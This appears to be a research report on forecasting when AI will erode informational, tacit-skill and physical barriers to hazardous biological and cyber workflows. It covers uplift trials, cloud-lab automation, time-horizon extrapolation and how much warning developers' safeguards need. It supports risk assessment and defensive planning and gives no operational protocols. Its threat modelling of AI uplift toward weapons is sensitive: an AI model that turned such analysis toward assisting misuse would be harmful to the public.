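The three scores cannot be averaged because they use different scales, even though they look alike. All three show that models which answer factual questions better than experts still have trouble deciding what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The informational barrier has several parts, and a forecaster who relies on the older question-and-answer tests will overestimate how much of it has gone.

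None of these tests involves anyone handling a sample. Even tests of data interpretation can use unrealistically clean data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use raw results, partly because earlier benchmarks relied on images and charts chosen for publication, which hide the ambiguity of daily work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which a model's ability to answer questions in a field did not reliably predict its competence in the laboratory.

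### When a robot does the bench work

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for remote customers. A person or an AI model writes the instructions, software checks them and converts them into machine commands, robots carry them out, and the laboratory sends back the results. If the machines can handle a step, the customer needs correct instructions for it but not hands-on skill. The barrier at that step is then informational rather than tacit, and AI models are quickly getting better at overcoming informational barriers.

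The largest demonstration so far connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, the model designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds and six months. The aim was to make a harmless test protein more cheaply, and the cost fell 40%, from the previous best of $698 per gram to $422. Software checked that the machines could carry out each design before the robots started. People prepared, loaded and unloaded the supplies.

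That description of the human role is accurate for the bench work, but Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that people also chose the problem, set the limits on what the model could vary, and decided what it should optimise. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools but also supplied better biological inputs, so that round doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model.

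Chan and colleagues describe several smaller demonstrations:

- Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4, designed and ran chemical reactions on automated equipment.
- In three validation experiments, scripts written by a 2025 OpenAI model successfully directed a liquid-handling robot.
- BioMARS, which combines AI agents with a two-armed robot, wrote procedures, translated them for the robot, detected errors, and carried out routine laboratory work about as well as people do by hand.

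The last of these is the most relevant to tacit skill because the robot did work that people usually learn by practice, but the result covers only one platform and one family of tasks.

These systems show that the conversion is possible for some steps, but they can't be used to measure the rate of progress in robotics because each used different equipment for a different job. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends separately measuring how well laboratory robots adapt and learn, how dexterous they are, how well they perceive their surroundings, and how complex a task they can manage. A laboratory may connect many instruments smoothly even though its machines can perform only a few movements, and a dexterous robot may be hard to connect to an AI agent. A forecaster studying a particular step should therefore identify which of these abilities the step needs and look for repeated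 results on that ability.

Claims about automated laboratories also need checking after publication. According to the same review, the scientists behind A-Lab, a well-known automated laboratory, issued a correction in January 2026 to their claims about how many of its materials were new and whether it had made them successfully. The review now cites A-Lab only as evidence that such a system can work as a whole.

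Industry surveys suggest that everyday use is still limited. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, 13% in automating scientific workflows and experiments, and 1% at the laboratory bench. These are opinions about commercial value, which would probably lag behind a change in what the technology can do.

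Automation also changes who controls the physical barrier. Customers of a cloud laboratory don't need their own instruments, but the company can ask who they are, question their purpose, or refuse their order. Getting the order accepted might then become their limiting step. A group with its own robots avoids this check but has to buy, install and maintain the robots.

### Tracking a step with one or two data points

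Repeating the same trial with newer models would provide the most useful new data point. METR's post suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether evaluators are still interpreting the faster written benchmarks correctly. The tasks, success criteria and type of recruit should stay the same. The organisers should also run the internet-only group again, because people and websites change, and include a group using the older models if the developers still offer them. Otherwise a forecaster could credit newer AI for an improvement that came from more capable recruits.

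A repeat trial of the same size could detect a large change in the main result but would probably miss a small one. With about 75 people per group, a trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, it would need about 435 people per group.

Studies of intermediate steps need far fewer participants, because more people reach those steps. In the task that Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed, 48% of those who requested materials had a workable plan. About 50 people per group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 75%. A repeat of the study should therefore record the plan and the bench work separately, to show whether newer models had removed the first obstacle even if few people finished the workflow.

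Forecasts made before the trial can help in interpreting the next trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the three core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16%. After learning the result, respondents gave median forecasts of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

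Suppose a forecaster wants to compare that slow forecast of 7% with a fast one of 20%. If k of 77 people succeed, the evidence favours the fast forecast by a factor of

(0.20 / 0.07)^k × (0.80 / 0.93)^(77 − k).

| Successes among 77 people | What the result favours |
|---|---|
| 5 | The slow forecast, by about 270 to 1 |
| 9 | The slow forecast, by about 2 to 1 |
| 15 | The fast forecast, by about 600 to 1 |

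One more trial could therefore nearly settle which of the two forecasts was closer, or provide almost no evidence either way. The large ratios overstate how confident anyone should be, because the calculation assumes that one of the two rates is right and that the new trial is a faithful repeat. Writing down the forecasts and the calculation before the trial still makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

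Parry and colleagues similarly asked respondents to forecast the consequences if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded in a 2026 repeat. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The respondents evidently thought that such a trial measured something relevant to the risk, but that many other things affected the risk too.

For automated laboratories, an evaluator can count human interventions per experiment instead of measuring a success rate. This means logging every time a person sets a goal, prepares an input, loads a machine, corrects an instruction, repairs a fault or interprets a result. The evaluator should also record how much skill each intervention required, because a machine that needs a technician to refill it twenty times is more useful to a novice than one that needs an expert to intervene once.

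The measured rate of human intervention can depend heavily on the unit of counting. If people had intervened ten times in each of the six rounds of the Ginkgo project, that would be one intervention for every 600 reactions, which sounds almost fully automatic, but also ten for every cycle of designing, running and interpreting experiments. The rate per cycle is usually better for forecasting, because the actor has to get through the whole cycle.

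Price and access are easier to track than skill. R&D World reports that in March 2026 Ginkgo launched an AI agent that takes a protocol in plain language and immediately quotes a price for running it. A researcher could submit the same small set of harmless protocols every six months and record the prices, the delivery times, how many protocols the laboratory can run unchanged, and what the company asks about the customer. Falling prices would show that the physical barrier was weakening for legitimate customers, but whether it was weakening for anyone else would depend mostly on the company's checks.

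### Why the data do not support a trend line

A single trial measures the success rate at only one point in time. A second trial would allow an estimate of the trend, but a very uncertain one. Suppose a repeat 18 months after the first finds nine successes among 77 people with AI, compared with four in the original trial. The success rate would have risen by a factor of 2.25, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. But the 95% interval for that factor runs from about 0.7 to 7, so the data would be consistent with anything from a decline to a doubling every six and a half months.

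Two points can't show the shape of the curve either. If the rate kept growing by a factor of 2.25 every 18 months, it would pass 100% by the fifth trial, so growth has to slow down. The rate might also jump, for example if a new robotic route opened. METR's and AISI's fits use many models tested on the same tasks, and even those trends changed substantially when new results arrived.

Fitting a trend line to the existing studies would be worse, because they measure different things. The written tests measure what a model knows, the novice trial measures what a beginner can do with a model's help, and the robot demonstrations measure what a model can do with expensive equipment and expert staff. Anterola and colleagues found the biological evidence too limited to set a quantitative threshold, and estimating a growth rate takes more data than setting a threshold. Until there are several comparable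 trials, a forecaster should give a range of dates for each barrier and say which result would change that range.

### How long the physical barriers will last

People who expect the barriers to last emphasise that laboratory work depends on local conditions. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that a written procedure always needs adapting to the equipment, supplies and expertise at hand, and that step-by-step AI help overlooks this. An analysis from the University of Cambridge calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point" because repeated physical testing is unavoidable.

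Others expect AI to gradually weaken the barriers. Harvard's Belfer Center argues that models can help users troubleshoot and substitute for know-how that once took decades to acquire. Jia and colleagues' warning against relying on novices' inexperience supports this view, as does the finding that bad advice caused many of the failures in the trial. Chan and colleagues take a middle position, concluding that AI still helps mostly with digital work but that automation is narrowing the gap between a design and a physical result.

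The objection about local conditions is strong against fixed instructions. It is weaker against a model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest a change, though many of the trial's participants never tried this. It is weaker still in a cloud laboratory, where equipment and conditions are standardised. But correct advice doesn't give anyone practice. Even on the generous figure of 41% success, most novices with a workable plan failed at the bench.

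Repeating the trial could show which side is closer to the truth. If newer models gave nearly everyone a workable plan and the success rate at the bench stayed near 41%, tacit skill would be the remaining barrier for that task. If the bench success rate also rose, models would be teaching or replacing some of the skill. A rise in overall completion alone would not distinguish these two cases.

The answer will also differ by barrier. The informational barrier is probably falling fastest, though the recent tests of experimental judgment suggest it remains. The need for tacit skill could remain a barrier for years in one task but prove minor in another, as it did for the easiest task in the trial. The physical barrier depends as much on prices, machines and suppliers' rules as on AI models, so model benchmarks are a poor guide to when it will fall.

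Most of this evidence concerns novices, and a low completion rate among undergraduates is weak evidence that a trained team would fail. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to turn information into practical ability more easily than lone actors, because they can pool skills and equipment. METR's post calls for starting pilot studies of AI help for experts now, because expert teams are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

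## Turning trends in single steps into a date

Cyber tasks and long software tasks have trend lines, but most laboratory steps do not. To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs AI's current performance on the step, the performance the workflow requires, and the rate of improvement. She must then combine the dates for all the steps, because one slow step can delay the whole workflow.

### Dating one step

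If an ability doubles at a steady pace, the time until it reaches the required level is

time = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ current level).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left. Going from a 2-hour time horizon to a 40-hour one is a twentyfold increase, or 4.3 doublings. This takes 15.6 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is close to recent estimates for software tasks, and 30 months if it doubles every 7 months, METR's original estimate. The table shows how long it would take to get from a 2-hour horizon to other levels.

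| Required horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 40 hours | 4.3 | 16 months | 30 months |
| 400 hours | 7.6 | 28 months | 54 months |

The formula works only if both levels refer to the same success rate and kind of task, and if the current level is that of a model the actor can get. A forecaster with no trend for her step may have to borrow a rate of improvement from other tasks. METR's *Featured Research* page summarises a study that found rates broadly similar to the seven-month doubling on nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics and computer use. That gives some support for borrowing a rate, but the starting level still has to come from a test of the step itself.

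Forecasters often know less about the required level than about the doubling time, although the doubling time gets more attention. Making the requirement ten times stricter adds 3.3 doublings, which is 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. Forecasters can easily make a mistake of that size. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about eleven times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, so choosing the wrong success rate can move the date by a year. Measuring the step in a specialist's hours instead of a general programmer's can move it by another year, because the two can differ by up to tenfold, as Naam acknowledges in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

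Witkin's complaint that METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes also applies here. A step that takes an expert ten hours with an opponent watching may need a model whose time horizon on METR's tasks is much longer than ten hours, and nobody has measured how much longer.

The current level can be just as uncertain. Lee's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate.

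An error in the doubling time matters less as the date gets closer, because fewer doublings remain. A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by 3.3 doublings no matter how close it is. Suppose a model has a 20-hour horizon and the step is thought to need 40. Choosing one rate over the other moves the date by only about three months. If the step really needs 400 hours, the date is at least a year later than estimated. With these rates, a tenfold uncertainty about the requirement matters more than the choice of rate once the model's horizon is within a factor of about eleven of the requirement.

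Forecasters can sometimes estimate the required horizon from a workflow that models have already completed. AISI's 32-step attack takes an expert about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, never finished it, while Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, sometimes did. In that case, the expert's working time was a fair guess at the required horizon. But success was easy to check and nobody defended the network, so a step that depends on judgment or faces an opponent may require a longer horizon.

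A range conveys the uncertainty in this forecast better than a single date. Suppose the forecaster is 80% confident that the requirement is between 10 and 160 hours, and 80% confident that the doubling time is between 3.6 and 7 months, with midpoints of 40 hours and 5 months. If she repeatedly draws a value for each and applies the formula, she gets a median of about 21 months and an 80% range of roughly 11 to 35 months. Learning the exact doubling time would narrow the range only to about 12 to 32 months. Learning the exact requirement would narrow it to about 16 to 30, so in this example she should spend her next month of research on the requirement.

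### Combining the steps

Each required step in a workflow is ready on the earliest date that any of its workable routes is ready. The workflow's closing date is the latest of these dates.

"Ready" has to mean good enough for the whole workflow to succeed at the stated rate. Finishing a four-step workflow in half of all attempts requires about 84% success at each step. A forecaster who takes the latest of four dates from a chart of 50% horizons will therefore predict a closing date that is too early.

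Because each date is uncertain, it is usually easier to choose a deadline and estimate the chance that every step is ready by then. Suppose three steps have chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being ready within a year. The chance that all three are ready depends on how they are related:

| Relationship between the steps | Chance that all are ready within a year |
|---|---|
| Independent | 16% |
| Linked by the overall pace of AI progress | 24% |
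| Perfectly aligned | 30% |
| Never all ready together | 0% |

The first figure is the product of the three chances. The third figure applies if the easier steps are always ready whenever the hardest one is, so only the hardest matters. Zero is possible because the second step has a 40% chance of not being ready, and the third step might be ready only in those cases. This could happen if developers had the resources to fix only one of the two weaknesses.

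The 24% comes from a simple model of shared progress, in which AI has an even chance of improving quickly or slowly over the year. The steps' chances are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 if progress is fast, and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 if it is slow. These average to the original 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, but the joint chance is 45% in the fast case and 2.4% in the slow one, which average to about 24%. For steps that all depend on the same models, a model like this is probably more realistic than assuming independence.

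A second way to complete the hardest step can matter as much as the correlation between steps. If the new route has a 0.2 chance of being ready, independently of the old one, the step's chance rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If the steps are also independent of each other, the workflow's chance rises from 16% to 24%.

The latest of the steps' median dates can be too early a forecast for the whole workflow. If three independent steps each have a median date of June 2028, the chance that all three are ready by then is only one in eight. Alternative routes make a step likely to be ready sooner. If a step has three independent routes, each with even odds of being ready by June 2028, the chance that at least one is ready by then is seven in eight. A simulation accounts for both effects. In each run, the forecaster draws an overall pace of progress, then a date for each route given that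 pace. She uses the earliest route date for each step and the latest step date for the workflow. A few thousand runs give her a range of dates for when every step will be ready.

The result will be only as good as the forecaster's estimate for the slowest step. If a hands-on step with no usable trend has between a 10% and a 50% chance of being ready, and every other step is nearly certain to be ready, then the whole workflow also has between a 10% and a 50% chance. Better trend lines for the computer-based steps won't narrow that range.

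### Why a slow step may speed up

Extrapolation assumes that a step that has improved slowly will keep doing so. Mollick argues in One Useful Thing that developers concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, which is a good reason to doubt this assumption. He calls such an obstacle a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem.

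Steps known to be weak attract more effort, but the effort may not succeed. Mollick notes that AI improved rapidly at mathematics once it became an obvious barrier. He also notes that language models do not permanently remember and learn from new tasks. Many companies are working on this, but a recent attempt to map AI abilities found very little improvement in memory.

A slow step is more likely to speed up if paying customers want the ability it requires and if a computer can quickly check success. Developers have strong reasons to make agents reliable over long tasks, and whatever they achieve will carry over to hazardous workflows, but they have no commercial reason to work on a skill that only an attacker needs. Newsroom America notes that developers find it harder to use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and earns rewards for success, where results are ill-defined or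 slow to confirm.

A forecaster can include a possible speed-up in her estimate. At 7 months per doubling, the step that needs 4.3 doublings is 30 months away. If developers focus on it after a year and the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, it will take about 21 months in total. She might give this faster path a probability of one in three and the slower path two in three.

### AI that speeds up AI research

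If AI helps developers build better AI, every step that depends on AI could also speed up at once. The main public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

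METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. The clearest evidence METR could publish was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

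That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Naam adds that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A forecaster who cares about the best model from any developer should probably give the 1.4 more weight than it got in the headlines.

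It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR put the share at about 80%, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain and that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. This may be compatible with METR's conclusion about computing power, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

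Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model gave far higher estimates of their own speed. In informal polls and interviews, they said on average that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would take 54% as long as before. The company would move only 1.8 times as fast, because the unassisted half would limit the pace of its research.

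The public cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR's staff saw that evidence, which is a reason to give their judgment some weight, but they said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

For a step that was doubling every four months in METR's baseline period, 4.3 doublings would take 17 months at the old pace, 13 months at 1.3 times that pace, under 9 at twice the pace, and under 6 at three times. A doubling time that already includes models from 2026 reflects some of the acceleration, so applying the speedup to it again would count that part twice. Part of METR's evidence also came from unreleased models, which don't benefit an outside actor until the developer releases them, someone steals them, or another company catches up.

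### Reasons for slower progress

METR saw no clear obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. The trend could bend downwards in several ways.

Some of the recent pace may come from a rapid, one-time expansion in the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to these models. Developers could expand this kind of training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power.

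Spending on agents can't keep growing at its recent rate either. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI*, the agents used by OpenAI's median researcher cost $1,500 a day in September 2026 and $2,400 in October, at the company's public prices. Another year of 62% monthly growth would bring the cost to more than $700,000 a day. Falling prices could allow more use for the same money, but if faster research depends on ever more agents, this source of speed will weaken.

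Human judgment may also remain the slow part of research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and thought people were better than AI at choosing promising directions. One specialist doubted that this advantage would last.

Other delays have little to do with AI's ability. Mollick points out that AI can find candidate drugs much faster, but researchers still have to recruit and monitor patients for clinical trials. A hazardous workflow may also include a delivery, a supplier's check or a slow physical process, and doubling times don't apply to those steps.

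Developers might also slow down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, while METR was still studying his company. If developers agreed to slow down and kept to the agreement, doubling times would lengthen in a way that no one could predict from past trends.

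The date depends heavily on when a slowdown begins. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the step that needs 4.3 doublings is ready after 16 months. If it returns to 7 months after a year, the step is ready after 19 months, because most of the progress would already have happened. If it returns to 7 months today, the step is ready after 30 months.

### Do capability scores have a meaningful scale?

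In all of these calculations, equal movements on a chart count as equal amounts of progress. Gregory Lewis objects that capability scores don't justify this assumption. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. Someone who gets six out of ten maths questions right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but that doesn't mean she is 50% better.

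More sophisticated measures have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model with ability C, taking a test of difficulty D, will score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a set to 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes come from the shape of the curve, which the index assumes is the same for every test. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and give different sizes.

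Time horizons have a real unit, the hour, but Lewis doubts that hours measure ability. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, compared with under six for its predecessor. If hours measured ability, that one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI research.

Lewis also suggests the acceleration in 2024 may be partly an artefact. Many new tests of reasoning appeared around the same time as reasoning models, and they separate models more sharply than the older tests. METR's suite has a similar transition from very short tasks to longer ones. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration on both measures, so their agreement would not independently confirm that progress sped up. He says the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

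The objection applies most strongly to claims about speed. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled depends on a point on the index meaning the same in 2026 as in 2024. The objection matters less for a forecast of when a model will reach a fixed score, because relabelling the scale moves the trend and the target together.

The choice of scale still matters when a forecaster extends the line beyond the data. Suppose a model's horizon was 2 hours a year ago and is 10 hours now, and the step needs 50. The horizon will reach 50 hours in one more year if it grows fivefold every year, but in five years if it grows by 8 hours every year. Exponential curves have fit past data well, which favours the first answer but does not guarantee it. Epoch AI fits several kinds of curve and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. A forecaster can do the same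 and widen her range of dates if the curves that predict well disagree.

Lewis's argument also makes the requirement harder to set. Even with a perfect forecast of a benchmark score, we wouldn't know which score is enough for the real step, and the relationship between the score and performance on that step may be far from linear. It is best to test the step directly as models improve, and to use the general index only where direct test results are missing.

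### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most biosecurity experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030. SecureBio's tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. Their own estimates therefore implied that the current risk was five times what they had thought.

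Forecasts of AI research have also been too cautious. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range was also too cautious.

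Forecasters made the opposite error on the novice laboratory trial, where their median forecast was about five times too high. Moving every date earlier to correct for past surprises would therefore have made the laboratory forecasts worse. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest keeping separate records of forecast accuracy for written tests, work on computers, and hands-on work.

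On a steep curve, a forecast can be far off on the level but close on the date, and the date is what matters to someone preparing defences. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter pointed out that the fastest curve in the *AI 2027* scenario showed 4 hours by the end of 2025, and correctly doubted that any model would get there that year. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported, so the forecast was too high by a factor of nine. But Naam gives 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026, so the forecast had the date wrong by only about four months.

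The curve was accurate at one early point, but that does not confirm the rest of it, which rose much faster. Naam reports that the curve implied tasks lasting months by late 2026, whereas his estimates from the companies' own work are in minutes.

Converting one measure into another adds error. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Anthropic's capability index to predict an 80% horizon of about 6 hours for Mythos Preview before METR had measured it. That is just over half a doubling above the 4 hours that Naam gives, or a little more than two months of progress at one doubling every four months, which is a good result for an indirect estimate. But Todd had described 6 hours as six months of progress in two, and the lower figure reduces this to about four months of progress in two.

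Threshold forecasts are harder to score. One forecast, posted on an online forum in the second half of 2025, gave median dates for several levels of AI help with biological weapons. It put basic help for novices in late 2025 and advanced help for experts in late 2026, with the later date based partly on METR's chart. It also predicted a 50% horizon of 8 hours around April 2026 and an 80% horizon of 8 hours around December. The April date was slightly late, since Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February, although the interval around that estimate starts at 5 hours.

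Both threshold dates have arrived, but nobody can say with confidence whether the forecast was right. The novice trial used models from before the first date, and no comparable public trial has tested experts. The forecaster predicted the trend well but guessed that an 8-hour horizon would mean "advanced help for experts", and there was no agreed way to test that guess.

### How to state a forecast

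A forecast that others can check needs four parts. The table shows them for a hypothetical forecast made in December 2026, using the ranges from the single-step example. In this case, AI already performs the other required steps well enough, and the best model that anyone can download has a 2-hour horizon at 80% success on the slowest step.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Novices using downloadable models complete the named workflow in half of their attempts, with one try at each step. |
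| Requirement | The slowest step needs a 40-hour horizon at 80% success, with an 80% range of 10 to 160 hours. The other steps together succeed at least 63% of the time. |
| Range | One chance in ten by November 2027, even odds by September 2028, and nine in ten by November 2029. |
| Evidence that would change it | Earlier: a model with a 10-hour horizon passes a direct test of the step, or a second route starts to work. Later: two new generations of models show no gain on the step. |

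The forecaster needs to include the 63% because 0.8 × 0.63 is about one half, the success rate in the scenario. If she leaves it out, someone could meet her stated requirement and still fail most of the time.

She should also work out in advance how far each result would move the date. If a direct test shows that a 10-hour horizon is enough, the step needs two fewer doublings than she assumed. At 5 months per doubling, her median becomes about 10 months earlier, in late 2027.

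## Working out how much warning is needed

A forecast of the closing date is useful only if people still have time to act on it. The warning time, which runs from the signal to the closing date, must be longer than the time needed to detect the signal, decide on a response and put safeguards in place. If those steps take ten months and the signal comes eight months before the closing date, the safeguards will be two months late even if the forecast is accurate.

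### How long a response takes

The signal might be a model reaching a set score on a direct test of the limiting step. Detecting it means waiting for the next test, running it and interpreting the results. If the signal is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, the average wait for the next test is half the testing interval.

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic is a rare case with published dates. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November, 12 weeks after starting work. A routine benchmark run is much quicker, although METR says limited capacity can delay its results for public models.

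There is little public evidence on how long decisions take. In June 2026 the leaders of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations, but doesn't estimate the delay. Developers' written rules also leave the timing unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. It was also unclear who had the final say.

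One documented period for building safeguards is just two weeks. In August 2026 Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for that long while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough to adjust existing controls, but it is weak evidence about how long a new monitoring system would take. No public figure for that seems to exist.

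### A response calendar

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months, takes one month to decide and needs six months to build safeguards. The last two figures are assumptions. The average wait for a test is three months, so the developer needs ten months of warning on average. If the signal appears just after a test, the developer needs thirteen.

With the 3.6-month doubling time used in the previous section, a model's time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between tests six months apart. A model just below the alarm level at one test could be at about three times that level by the next.

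The developer therefore has to set the alarm well below the level that the workflow requires. To get W months of warning when ability doubles every D months, it should use

alarm level = required level ÷ 2^(W/D).

The table applies this to a step that requires a 40-hour horizon, using the longest wait for a test. Safeguards built in advance still take half a month to check and switch on, about as long as Z.ai's delay.

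| Testing and safeguards | Warning needed on average | Longest | Growth between tests | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-monthly tests, safeguards built after the alarm | 10 months | 13 months | 3.2-fold | 3.3 hours |
| Monthly tests, safeguards built after the alarm | 7.5 months | 8 months | 1.2-fold | 8.6 hours |
| Six-monthly tests, safeguards built in advance | 4.5 months | 7.5 months | 3.2-fold | 9.4 hours |
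| Monthly tests, safeguards built in advance | 2 months | 2.5 months | 1.2-fold | 25 hours |

Building in advance saves 5.5 months on average, and monthly testing saves 2.5. Building in advance also works for laboratory steps, where frequent testing is hardly possible because a single trial of novices took more than a year. However, the developer pays for safeguards it may never use.

These figures leave out the time to interpret a test. If that took 12 weeks, as METR's study did, the warning needed in every row would increase by almost three months.

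A safety margin set as a fixed multiple gives less warning when progress speeds up. A developer that relied on METR's original seven-month doubling time and wanted 13 months of warning would set its alarm at 11 hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would go from 11 hours to 40 in less than seven months.

People close to the data can make this mistake too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasts that looked much too conservative a month after publication. The older trend implied that the longest time horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February.

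Developers' frameworks only partly address these problems. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR in which nine of twelve safety policies had requirements for how often to evaluate models. An interval fixed in months allows more growth between tests when progress is faster, so it would be better to set a limit on that growth. Keeping it below 1.5-fold means testing about every two months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and about every four months if it is seven.

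Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous abilities may arise unexpectedly, and that companies should specify their safeguards in advance. They found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later, which takes longer. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and a safety margin can't be measured without a defined limit. The scores are based on written commitments from 2025, and actual practice may be better or worse.

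### What shortens the warning

The calendar assumes that a test shows everything a model can do for the actor in question. If the actor can get k times the measured horizon, the closing date comes D × log₂(k) months earlier than the measurement implies. With a doubling time D of 3.6 months, a twofold underestimate makes the date 3.6 months earlier, and a threefold one makes it 5.7 months earlier. The error cancels if the required level came from a test with the same weakness, because both figures are then too low by the same factor.

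Internal use of a model can create danger before anyone outside the company has tested it. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could believe there had been a single jump without any lasting change of pace. A forecaster worried about incidents inside a company, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, should therefore count warning time from the first internal use. If staff use a model for three months before its first hazard test, three months of warning are lost. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use, according to Stelling and colleagues.

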